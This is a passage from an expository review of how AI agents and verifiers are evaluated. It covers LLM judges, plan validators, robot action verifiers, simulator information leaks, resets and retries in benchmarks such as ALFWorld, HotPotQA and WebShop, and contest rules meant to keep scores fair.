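Asking several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. About a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A single call to a random judge passed 93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.84. Taking the majority of nine calls raised the rates to 95.5 and 53.4 per cent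 and slightly lowered the factor to 1.79.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. By contrast, a learned score that combined many verifiers did better on MATH-500 than on GPQA, relative to the judges. It chose a right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81 per cent for the judges, but only about 43 per cent of the time on GPQA, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge. Anyone who relies on a scorer therefore needs to check it on the kind of task they will use it for.

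### Checking a plan against rules

Researchers in automated planning have long used a stricter kind of verifier, called a validator. They describe a domain by listing the facts that hold at the start, the conditions each action requires and the facts each action changes. The validator goes through a plan step by step, checking each action's conditions and updating the facts, and then checks whether the goal is true. PlanBench, a benchmark that includes problems such as restacking blocks, grades language models' plans this way. In the LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan, checkers send back any errors they find, and the model tries again.

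If the description of the domain is complete and correct, a validator never passes a bad plan, so *f* is zero and the accuracy formula gives 100 per cent. But people or language models have to write that description, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot systems, points out that a formal check is only as good as the match between the description and the physical world. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes a related check called Text2Motion, which scores a sequence of skills by whether the robot's controllers could carry it out. Somebody has to maintain its symbolic description by hand.

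Whether a validator is fair depends on the facts it starts with. In a block-stacking problem, the task description gives the position of every block, so the validator and the planner have the same information. In the mug room, a validator that contains only the rules for actions can reject a plan that forgets to open the drawer. If someone adds the fact that the mug is in drawer 4, the same program will also reject every plan for the other nine drawers, and so supply privileged information.

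Huang and colleagues could have used this distinction in VirtualHome. Before the one graded attempt, a validator with the simulator's rules but no facts about the particular home could have rejected any plan that pours milk without first picking it up. Where the result depended on something unknown, such as whether a door was open, the validator would have had to assume the plan would work. This would have fixed the foreseeable mistakes without revealing anything about the home.

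### Choosing a robot's next movement

Robot researchers now use verifiers at a much finer scale. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short movement. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model samples several movements, a verifier scores them, and the robot makes the highest-scoring one. The process then repeats with new images. The episode runs only once, so it is a single graded attempt even if the verifier has made many choices.

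*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained its verifier on recordings of expert demonstrations with a robot arm. At each recorded moment, the researchers sampled several movements from an existing model and labelled those closer to the expert's as better, which produced 20 million comparisons without further human labelling. Closeness to one recording is an imperfect guide to success, because an arm can often grasp a cup from either side. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) uses the same kind of label.

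Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained on actual outcomes instead. They ran the robot 100 times on each simulated task and recorded whether each run succeeded, then trained a small network to predict success from recent images, recent movements and a proposed next movement. At each step, the robot chose between just two candidate movements.

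Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, noticed that a grasp is much easier to judge afterwards than beforehand. In their simulated task, an arm had to grab a moving bottle. They trained one model, the reader, to recognise success from a 1.2-second clip around the moment the gripper closed. With about 280 labelled grasps, it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. A model given only the scene and the planned movement did so 70 per cent of the time, even with ten times as many labelled episodes. The researchers therefore had the reader score a large set of unlabelled recordings and trained a verifier to predict those scores from the scene and the planned movement, so the verifier didn't need a recording during the test.

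| Source of the verifier | Task | Success without the verifier (%) | Success with the verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | Physical arm, four unfamiliar tasks | 35 | 60 |
| Kwok and colleagues | Simulated arm, ten long tasks | 49.8 | 56.5 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Physical arm, three tasks | 44.7 | 67.3 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Simulated arm, four tasks | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| Hong and colleagues | Simulated arm, moving bottle | 47.5 | 69.0 |

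The result in the first row comes from only 40 trials per method, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 25 points. Hsieh and colleagues checked that their simulated gain came from the ranking by having the robot choose between its two candidates at random. It then succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, about the same as with one candidate.

The gains were also uneven. Kwok and colleagues found no improvement on two of the ten long tasks, both of which involved moka pots. Their robot did worse with an older verifier, V-GPS, succeeding in 30 per cent of the physical trials, compared with 35 per cent when it made the first movement it sampled.

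One verifier that Hong and colleagues tested, a neural network trained directly on a small number of success labels, got worse as it received more candidates. It did best with two candidates, and with the full set it succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, less than the 47.5 per cent achieved by choosing at random. A different type of model trained on the same labels reached 59.6 per cent, so the small number of labels alone doesn't explain the failure.

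Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate can go wrong in this way because the choice depends increasingly on the highest scores as the number of candidates grows. If the verifier gives a few bad grasps extremely high scores, a large set of candidates is likely to include one of them. Wan and colleagues expect a verifier's errors to average out when it ranks candidates produced without using its scores. The bottle experiment is a counterexample, since the motion planner proposed the grasps without access to the scores.

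When the researchers ran each of 16 grasps twice, chose the best and scored it on a third run, the success rate was 85.4 per cent, 16 points higher than with the best verifier in that experiment. Chance explains little of this gap, because a grasp usually had the same outcome each time. But the verifier had only the plan and the first second of video, so some of the gap may come from facts about the bottle's later movement that even a better verifier couldn't have recovered from those inputs.

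Scoring also takes time. Kwok and colleagues' system can sample and check 16 movements about one and a half times a second, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. When Hsieh and colleagues used large models as verifiers, a typical decision took 27.7 seconds with GPT-5 and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra. With their own small network, it took 0.7 seconds, hardly longer than without a verifier, and neither large model had a higher success rate.

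All of these verifiers learned from earlier experience, so a fair test depends on what that experience included. According to *E-TTS* (2026), its verifier's training data excluded every test environment and test task. Hsieh and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each task, but tested it from starting positions that weren't in its training data. That design is reasonable for a robot that will practise a job before doing it, but would be wrong for a study of how a robot performs a job it has never done. When the robot must act, the verifier should have only the information the robot has. In *VeriSpace* (2026), the verifier receives the current camera images, the robot's state and the instruction.

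### When a simulator gives the answer away

A verifier can also predict each plan's outcome and judge the prediction. It might use a physics simulator or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts future images or states from past ones and a proposed action. Either can be fair, depending on where its information about the room comes from.

Suppose the planner builds a simulated mug room from its own camera images. The simulation has ten drawers in the right places, but the planner has to guess what is inside them. It can make ten versions of the room, with the mug in a different drawer each time, and run every plan in all ten. Each well-formed plan works in one version, so the simulation correctly gives each a 10 per cent chance of success, and the planner has no reason to prefer drawer 4.

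The evaluator's simulator already has the mug in drawer 4. If the system is allowed to run its plans in that simulator first, even in a saved copy that doesn't count towards the score, it will find the right plan immediately. Choosing a plan this way is oracle selection, even though the system makes only one official attempt.

Hong and colleagues measured how much the source of the predictions can matter. They used 48 simulated scenes in which a robot could push an object in one of four ways. When the simulator itself supplied images of the results, a simple distance measure identified the best push in all 48 scenes. When a world model called DreamDojo generated the images, the same measure was right 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Since the measure made no errors with the simulator's images, the fault lay in DreamDojo's predictions. The perfect score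 doesn't indicate what a real robot could achieve, because a robot can't see the results of all four pushes before choosing one.

Privileged information can also enter through the check for success. Wan and colleagues explain that many simulated benchmarks decide whether a task is complete by reading the exact position of each object. A physics engine supplies these positions, while a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors. An evaluator can properly use the exact positions to grade the final result, but a verifier that reads them while choosing the next movement is using information a real robot would lack.

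An evaluator can test for this kind of leak by changing only what the agent cannot observe. If the evaluator moves the mug from drawer 4 to drawer 7 and shuts both drawers, a fair verifier should rank the plans in the same order as before.

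## What happens when an agent may reset the world and try again?

An agent that may start again after a failure can use what it found out the first time. Shinn and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, the text-based household. When their agent failed a task, it wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong. The program then returned the room to its starting state, and the agent tried again with access to the note. Within 12 trials, it completed 130 of 134 tasks. The notes could help by making the agent better at household tasks or by recording where things were in that particular room.

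### Twelve trials in the same room

The agent was GPT-3 running a method called ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing a thought and issuing a command. The six types of task included finding a spatula in a drawer and chilling a tomato in the fridge.

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an agent is hopelessly stuck, so the researchers had to decide when to end a trial. They ended it if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. Both conditions depend only on the agent's commands and the replies to them, so the rule itself reveals nothing about the room. The advantage came from the reset, which gave the agent another 30 actions in the same room while it kept its three most recent notes.

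For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent under the same rules but without the notes. After each failure, the program reset the room and the agent started over. The agent without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points behind the agent with notes.

Both agents had the same number of trials, and a task counted as solved once any trial succeeded, so extra chances alone can't explain the 22-point gap. The notes made the difference, but this comparison doesn't show what was in them.

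### The lamp on desk 1

Shinn and colleagues give one detailed example. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a room with 18 places to look, including six drawers, six shelves and two desks. In the first trial, the agent decided to find a mug first and started with drawer 1. After searching the drawers, it went to desk 1, saw a mug, a desk lamp and four other objects, and picked up the mug.

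The agent now only had to switch on the lamp in front of it, but it set out to find a lamp instead. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried twice to switch it on, and the trial ended in failure.

The agent's note contained advice to look for the lamp before the mug and the fact that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial, the agent therefore went to desk 1 first, took the mug and switched on the lamp, completing the task in three commands.

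The first attempt failed because the agent lost track of a lamp it had seen a few steps earlier. Hidden state had little to do with this, since the agent had already seen everything it needed. Checking what is in view before searching elsewhere would have been a useful lesson for any room, but the note leaves this out. Looking for the lamp first might help a little in other rooms. The second trial was so short because the agent knew about desk 1, and it would have gone to the wrong place if it had used the same knowledge in a room with the lamp on a shelf.

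Other notes probably taught more general lessons. Without notes, the agent's most common error was to carry on as if it held an object it had never picked up, and the notes eliminated almost all of these cases. Checking that you hold an object before using it is good practice in any kitchen. But Shinn and colleagues also say that memory helps when a room has too many surfaces and containers to check, because the agent can search it thoroughly over several trials. As in the drawer calculation, the agent rules out more places with each trial.

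The limit of 30 actions makes such facts especially valuable. Visiting all 18 places in the lamp room and opening the six drawers takes 24 actions, which leaves only six for the task. If an agent can check nine places before it has to start over, and always searches in the same order, it will never reach the other nine, whereas an agent with notes can check them in its second trial. A baseline that retries without notes could therefore stop improving even if it handled objects as skilfully as the agent with notes.

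Twelve trials also give the agent up to 360 actions. A single episode of 360 actions would be a useful comparison, since the agent could search the whole room without a reset.

In the printed example, desk 1 holds the same six objects in both trials, so the 130 completed tasks reflect an unknown mix of learning how to act and learning where objects are. A more direct test would move the objects at each reset, so that only notes about how to act would help.

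The method failed in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. They attribute the failure to the task's need for very varied search queries. A failed attempt may also reveal less in WebShop, since buying the wrong product rules out very little of the shop's stock.

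### Two standards in one paper

Shinn and colleagues apply a stricter rule to programming than to ALFWorld. They write that some earlier systems relied on ground-truth tests that "invalidate pass@1 eligibility", whereas their own programming agent used tests it wrote itself. In ALFWorld, however, the environment signalled success, and a task counted as solved if any trial succeeded. By the programming standard, only the first trial would qualify as pass@1.

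The household experiment can reasonably allow retries because it studies learning from failure, which requires letting an agent fail and try again. The paper plots the share of ALFWorld tasks solved after each trial and doesn't call the result pass@1. Readers can therefore take the first point on the curve as the single-attempt score and later changes as the effect of retrying.

The defence works for the curve, but less well for the figure of 130 out of 134 quoted alone. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using separate tables for agents that made one trial at each of the 134 tasks and agents that could retry. Reflexion is in the second table, at 97 per cent after 11 rounds of refinement. The paper's own agent, which was trained in successive rounds, is in both. Its best version solved 96 per cent of the tasks in a single trial. The score rises to 100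 per cent when a task counts as solved if any of four versions solved it.

### When the answer key decides whether to retry

The conflict between the two standards is sharper in Shinn and colleagues' experiment on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each answer, the program told the agent whether it exactly matched the correct one. If it didn't, the agent wrote a note and tried again, giving up after three failures in a row. Accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent when GPT-4 looked up articles itself, and from 68 to 80 per cent when it had the relevant passages from the start. The table labels these results pass@1, although the program used the correct answers to determine which questions the agent could retry.

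Luck explains little of the gain, because agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed the first time. Shinn and colleagues also point out that the agent never saw the correct answer. But it learned which of its answers were wrong, and it stopped once it had a right one. Exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so the agent may also have learned from some retries how an answer had to be phrased.

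Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much this kind of method depends on the answer key. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the household-planning study.) They asked models to review and correct their own answers for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped once an answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and HotPotQA.

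| Model and questions | First answer | Corrected with the key | Corrected without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Part of the reason is that the key keeps right answers from being changed, so the score can't go down. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang, Chen and colleagues add that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model.

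The answer key is especially useful on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so random guessing among the options not yet rejected would correct a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. This would raise GPT-3.5's initial score of 75.8 per cent to 87.9 per cent. The model reached 89.7 per cent, so nearly all of its 14-point gain could have come from being told when it was wrong.

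Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured the same effect on questions with four options. They told five models only whether their first answer was right. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct a third of the wrong answers. The models corrected between 17 and 41 per cent, and two of the five did much worse than guessing. Models benefited more reliably from being told they were right, after which they kept their answer at least 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 80.1 per cent at first, 79.1 after reconsidering without feedback, and 86.5 after being told whether it was right.

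Even after explaining a mistake in writing, a model may repeat it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that met a set of rules, told them which ones had failed, and had them explain the failures before trying again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent, but it couldn't have fallen, because the final score kept every question that was valid the first time. Of the new attempts that failed, 85 per cent failed in the same way as before, and the researchers conclude that much of the gain came from simply having another chance.

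This criticism applies less to the household agent. A model usually can't tell from a quiz question whether its answer was right, so the answer key gives it new information. An agent in a room can see that a command had no effect, and Shinn and colleagues' rule for giving up used only observations of that sort. The household result depends more on the lamp being in the same place after every reset.

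### Going back to an earlier web page

Some agents return to a point partway through a task instead of starting the whole episode again. In tree search, an agent tries several actions from one state, looks at the results, and goes back to whichever state seems most promising. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, describe a version called LATS. It chooses the next state *s* to explore by calculating

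$$\text{UCT}(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

*V*(*s*) is the current estimate of how good state *s* is, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *p* is the state before *s*, and *w* sets how strongly the search favours states it has rarely visited. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited *p* ten times. A state with a value of 0.6 and eight visits scores 1.14, while one with a value of 0.3 and two visits scores 1.37. The search tries the second state, despite its lower value, because it has visited that state fewer times.

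When a run ends, the environment returns the result and the program updates the value of every state along the way. If the run succeeded, the search stops. On HotPotQA, the search therefore stops when an answer matches the answer key, which Zhou and colleagues call an "oracle setup". With GPT-3.5, a single ReAct run answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly, the best of 50 runs answered 38 per cent, and LATS answered 63 per cent using up to 50 runs. The methods that retried all used the answer key, so comparing them is reasonable, but none of their scores measures how often a single submitted answer would be right.

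In WebShop, which has more than a million products, an episode ends with a purchase. LATS could make up to 30 runs per request, so it could buy one product after another and learn how well each matched the request before choosing the best. It succeeded on 38 per cent of 50 requests, compared with 28 per cent for a single ReAct run. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an agent can return to earlier states, which isn't always possible.

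In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) guided an agent's search with a language model's judgments instead of the final verdict. The agent worked on private copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a classified-ads site. To return to an earlier page, the program reset the whole site and repeated the actions that had led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text. The language model judged from screenshots whether each state was a success, on the way to one, or a failure. The agent then committed to the most promising path.

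On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time without search, 37.0 per cent with search and the language model as judge, and 43.5 per cent when the true verdict replaced the judge. The oracle therefore added 6.5 points. The first 12.5 points came without it but still depended on being able to reset the environment, since the agent could click a button, see what the site did, and undo it before committing to anything.

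These exploratory clicks didn't count towards the limit on actions either. On the full set of 910 tasks, the searching agent succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time while committing to at most five actions, and an agent without search succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time with a limit of 30. The comparison is a fair measure of what search adds on a resettable site, but describing the searching agent as more efficient would be misleading.

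On a live website, some actions, such as placing an order, can't be undone. Koh and colleagues recommend keeping them out of the search. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided trial actions altogether by having a language model predict what each candidate action would do. Their agent carried out only the action with the best predicted result.

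On 233 tasks on the private sites, an agent that neither searched nor predicted succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time. Prediction raised this to 23.6 per cent and tree search to 26.2 per cent. Prediction achieved about 70 per cent of the gain from search without undoing any actions, and the remaining difference is only about six tasks. Prediction took about three minutes per shopping task, compared with 13 for tree search. The researchers couldn't run tree search on two sets of tasks on live websites because they had no way to reset the sites. Prediction raised success from 26 to 37 per cent on one set and from 20.2 to 25.0 per cent on the other.

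*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) kept the search but limited it to what the agent could undo. The program treats most buttons as risky and most links as safe, and it puts off risky actions until they seem worthwhile. After each action, it checks what the browser sent to the server. A request that only fetches data is probably harmless. If a request submits or deletes data, it has probably changed something, so the program discards every earlier state and continues from the current page. The agent doesn't depend on a reset that an ordinary user of the site wouldn't have, but a button it wrongly considers safe can still do damage before the program checks the request.

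### The same argument over Atari

Researchers who train agents on old Atari video games had a similar argument years earlier. The standard simulator was deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses always produced the same game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) explains that an algorithm could memorize a good sequence and score highly while playing open-loop, without responding to the screen.

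The usual remedy is sticky actions, where the simulator sometimes ignores the agent's chosen action and repeats the previous one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested this with a 25 per cent chance of repetition. On the game Asterix, the average score of the Brute, a program that exploits determinism, fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a neural network that responds to what is on the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

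The announcement of *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) revived the debate over whether an agent may use resets. The algorithm saved promising moments in a game, restored them, and explored from there. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that an agent may train in a deterministic, resettable simulator but must be tested in one with randomness. They therefore used the solutions found through resets as demonstrations to train a network to play reliably when the game was less predictable. The network averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier methods averaged around 11,500.

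Sticky actions prevent an agent from succeeding by replaying a fixed sequence, but they don't change the layout of the game. An agent can still benefit from knowing the map if it can recover when an action goes wrong. The equivalent in ALFWorld would be to repeat some of the agent's commands while leaving the lamp on desk 1. An evaluator has to put the agent in a different room to find out whether its lessons apply elsewhere.

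### Lessons from other rooms

Yang and colleagues trained their agent's model on 600 ALFWorld tasks and tested it on the 134 others. The agent could make many attempts at a training task, but none of its training data came from the test tasks, so it had no chance to memorise the test rooms. It still scored 96 per cent in a single trial, almost the same as Reflexion's 97 per cent after repeated trials. The two agents used different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method of learning is better.

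In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) applied the same separation to written lessons. One model, the actor, gets a batch of three or five tasks of the same type and one attempt at each. A second model, the reflector, reads what happened and rewrites the actor's general instructions, which the actor then uses on a new batch. Because the new tasks are different, a note that the lamp was on desk 1 is useless, and the reflector has to find advice that applies more widely. In one example, the actor kept failing to cool a potato, and the reflector told it to consider the fridge first.

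The researchers also trained reflectors to give better advice. They used four types of household task for training and two others for testing, so a reflector couldn't memorise good instructions for the test. The table shows the actor's success rates on separate tasks of the two test types when the reflector learned from batches of three.

| Type of task | Original instructions (%) | Untrained reflector (%) | Trained reflector (%) |
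|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 |

Even the untrained reflector found lessons that helped with other tasks. The scores are far below Reflexion's 97 per cent, but the actor was a small model with about seven billion parameters and had only one attempt at each task. Training didn't always help. In MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games, the trained reflector did worse than the untrained one on one of four task types with batches of three tasks.

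The design still leaks information about the test tasks. Each run produced ten new sets of instructions, and the researchers tried all ten on the same fixed group of test tasks, then reported the best set's score. As with the household planner's settings, luck can inflate that score. Both reflectors had this advantage, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the original instructions, whose score is a plain average.

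The same choice affects another finding. Shalev and colleagues report that performance kept improving over the ten rounds, but their graph shows the best score so far, which can't fall even if later instructions are worse. Choosing the instructions on a separate group of tasks would avoid both problems.

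## When is trial and error a legitimate part of the task?

An agent can also try again without a reset. If it opens drawer 1 and finds no mug, it can walk to drawer 2. Nobody would call that cheating, because a person looking for a mug does the same. But in the room of ten drawers, finding a drawer empty gives the agent the same information as a failed plan for that drawer. The two cases differ in how the agent gets that information and what it gives up to get it.

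Within one episode, the agent finds out which drawer holds the mug by opening drawers, as a robot in a real room would, and this uses up actions. Suppose an episode allows 12 actions. Walking to a drawer and opening it takes two, and taking the mug, returning to the desk and putting it down takes three. The agent can check four of the ten drawers and still finish, so it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If it may reset the room once and keep its memory, it always succeeds by the end of the second episode, because it can open six drawers in the first and then either go straight to the mug or check the remaining four in the second.

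Mistakes also persist within an episode. If an agent drops the mug and breaks it, the mug stays broken until the environment is reset, and the agent has to deal with that.

Staying within one episode doesn't guarantee a fair test, though. A simulator could reveal the number of the right drawer after the first wrong guess, leave failed actions out of the count, or undo their effects. Evaluators have to decide each of these points separately.

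### Feedback during a run

Huang and colleagues' household planner wrote its whole plan without seeing the home. Later in 2022, the study's lead author, Wenlong Huang, also led *Inner Monologue*, an early closed-loop method for robots directed by language models. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as feeding success detection into planning. If the robot fails to grip the mug, the language model receives that result before planning the next step, and can direct the robot to try again instead of sending it to the desk without the mug.

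Letting a robot retry a failed grip is consistent with allowing only one plan per task, because the second grip takes place in the same room, with the mug wherever the first attempt left it. But someone or something has to detect the failure, and a fair detector, like a fair verifier, uses only the robot's own sensors.

### What an agent learns when an action fails

Three studies from 2026 give agents different amounts of feedback. *CausGround* adapts VirtualHome so that a model works from pictures. At each step, the model sees three images of the scene, chooses one action and learns whether it succeeded. The simulator also produces a reason for each failure, but *CausGround* withholds it from the model.

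The test has 75 tasks, grouped into short, medium and long. An agent may try up to 20 actions on a short task, 40 on a medium one and 60 on a long one, and failed actions count toward the limit. These limits are generous, at four to five times the average length of the reference solutions.

Even so, three versions of the Qwen3.5 model completed only 24.9 per cent of the tasks on average. In one episode, the model identified the right chair but repeatedly ordered the character to sit down when the character wasn't near it. Raman and colleagues had found that the bare message "Task Failed" helped a planner a great deal, but these models received the equivalent message and could still get stuck.

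CausGround adds a library of rules about what each action requires and changes. With the library, average success rose to 53.3 per cent. The researchers built it by trial and error before the test. They carried out actions in VirtualHome, varying one fact at a time, and kept the facts that decided the outcome. For example, putting bread in the fridge fails if the door is shut, but the colour of the fridge makes no difference. The resulting 5,614 rules amount to ordinary training as long as they describe kinds of object and not the contents of a test home.

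VirtualHome sometimes draws a scene that doesn't match its own records, such as a cup still on the table after the character has picked it up. The researchers corrected these pictures by giving an image-editing model the true change of state. Because a corrected picture could have shown the agent the inside of a shut drawer, they instructed the model not to show anything inside a closed container or outside the camera's view, and they checked the results.

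The same study compares writing a whole plan at the start with choosing one action at a time in RoboCasa, another kitchen simulator. Without the library, average success was 26.9 per cent for whole plans and 43.0 per cent step by step. With it, the figures were 38.9 and 57.0 per cent. Some of the step-by-step advantage probably comes from the test itself. The researchers checked actions against recordings of successful runs. A matching action moved the recording forward. An inapplicable one left the kitchen unchanged and counted towards a limit of 25 attempts, so the agent could keep guessing until it reached the limit. The researchers also dropped tasks in which any method's action led away from the recording. They did this separately for the two procedures, so the two averages may cover different tasks.

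In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores before it attempts the task. It has up to 20 steps in VirtualHome, or 55 in ALFWorld, to go to places, open containers and look inside. After each step it receives a new image and, if the step failed, a short error message. It may pick up an object to check its location and then put it back. Once it has found what the task requires, it writes a complete plan and commits to it.

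In the mug room, this agent would open drawers until it saw the mug before writing a plan. The plan is open-loop, but the 10 per cent limit on open-loop plans doesn't apply, because it holds only when the agent has to commit before looking. Anyone who copies the design has to start the plan in the room as the exploration left it, because resetting the room first would turn the exploration into an uncounted first trial.

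For the planning stage, Albinhassan and colleagues supply a formal description of what each action requires and changes, like those used by the validators described earlier. Their program blocks any action the description rules out and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, without touching anything in the room. Depending on the size of the model, the agent completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent of 134 in ALFWorld. When the largest model instead chose each action directly from the current image, it completed 62.5 per cent in VirtualHome and 26.9 per cent in ALFWorld.

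Exploration alone doesn't account for that difference. When the same large model received the facts from the exploration but had to plan without the formal description or the search, it completed 59.0 per cent of the VirtualHome tasks and 16.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. Knowing where everything was didn't help much when the model wrote steps that the simulator couldn't run. With the full method, most of the remaining failures came from the exploration, when the agent overlooked something such as a fork that blended into the tabletop.

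Wei and colleagues give the agent the least help. Their benchmark has 870 household tasks, and a shared program carries out every model's actions in the same way, so a failure can't be due to clumsy arm movements. After each action, the model receives only images and a text confirmation that the action has finished, even if the program refused to carry it out. They withhold the reasons for failures because the controllers in real robots rarely report them, and to test whether a model can judge an outcome from what it sees.

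They apply the same principle to the software around the model. Some of their agents include a controller that steps in when the model keeps repeating itself. Its messages include only the limit the agent has reached and the tools it may still use. The controller can therefore stop a fifth search of the kitchen, but it can't reveal that the mug is in the bedroom.

| Study | What the agent receives after an action | Limit |
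|---|---|---|
| *CausGround*, in VirtualHome | Images, and whether the action succeeded | 20 to 60 actions |
| Albinhassan and colleagues, while exploring | An image, and a short error message after a failure | 20 or 55 steps |
| Wei and colleagues, with targets named | Images only | 24 to 48 actions, plus extra for recovering from planned failures |

The best model in Wei and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1 per cent of the tasks, while people using the same interface completed 95.4 per cent. Telling the models whether their last action had achieved its purpose, which the main comparison did not do, raised success by between 6.8 and 12.4 points. Giving them the true state of every visible object raised it by at most 3.6 points. Success messages like those in CausGround therefore help substantially, so scores obtained with them aren't comparable with scores obtained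 from images alone.

An agent can partly make up for the missing message by checking its own work. Wei and colleagues built an agent that compares the images before and after each action, keeps notes on what remains to be done and limits repetition. This raised one mid-sized model's success rate from 18.5 to about 37 per cent without any information from the simulator.

Ending an episode automatically can also reveal that the task is complete, even if the agent never receives a message. In *CausGround*, the simulator ends the episode as soon as the task is complete, so an agent that reaches the goal without noticing still gets the credit. Wei and colleagues instead require the agent to decide that it has finished. They calculate that ending each run when the goal was first met would have added between 9.0 and 11.7 points.

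The researchers also made some actions fail on purpose to test recovery. For example, a grasp might slip or a cupboard might swing shut again. They did not reset the environment after a slip, so the model had to notice it and pick the object up again. They ran 180 of these tasks with and without the planned failures. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 72.8 per cent without them and 59.6 per cent with them, even though the researchers had allowed extra actions for recovery.

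Whether feedback is fair depends on what the robot can sense. A gripper can often sense that it has closed on nothing, so a message that the grasp failed adds little information. Few robots can sense whether a plate is clean, so a message about that usually tells the planner something the robot could not have detected.

### One run per arrangement

A contest needs rules about trial and error that teams can't easily get around. The BEHAVIOR Challenge sets no limit on how many times a simulated robot can try a door handle within a run. The robot's score is the share of the task's goal conditions that hold at the end. By default, the 2026 edition stops a run after one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration.

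In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a standard track and a track that allowed privileged information, with equal prizes for each. Even on the standard track, systems could use the simulator's segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. The 2026 edition has a single track, which allows neither privileged information nor the simulator's segmentation.

Both editions allow privileged information during training, but the 2025 rules forbade teams from collecting training data on the arrangements used for evaluation, because a robot trained on that data could learn where things were in the test rooms.

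The rule of one run per arrangement is much stricter than the rules within a run. Teams report results on ten published arrangements of each task and may practise on ten others. In an update on 9 October 2026, a week before the deadline, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) repeated the ban on combining the best results and told teams to submit a single evaluation of their final system. Teams have a considerable incentive to break the rule, because a robot that succeeds on an arrangement in 30 per cent of runs will succeed at least once in three runs 66 per cent of the time.

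Teams run this stage on their own computers, so the organisers can't easily detect unreported extra runs. The organisers require videos and inspect the code that passes observations to the robot, checking for tricks such as teleporting it. As a stronger safeguard, they test the leading systems themselves on hidden arrangements, and those scores replace the public ones in the final ranking. They also hid the leaderboard during the last week of submissions. A robot that loses its network connection doesn't get a second attempt. The evaluator resends the current observation and the run continues, with the lost time counted against the robot.

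### Games that the player has to figure out

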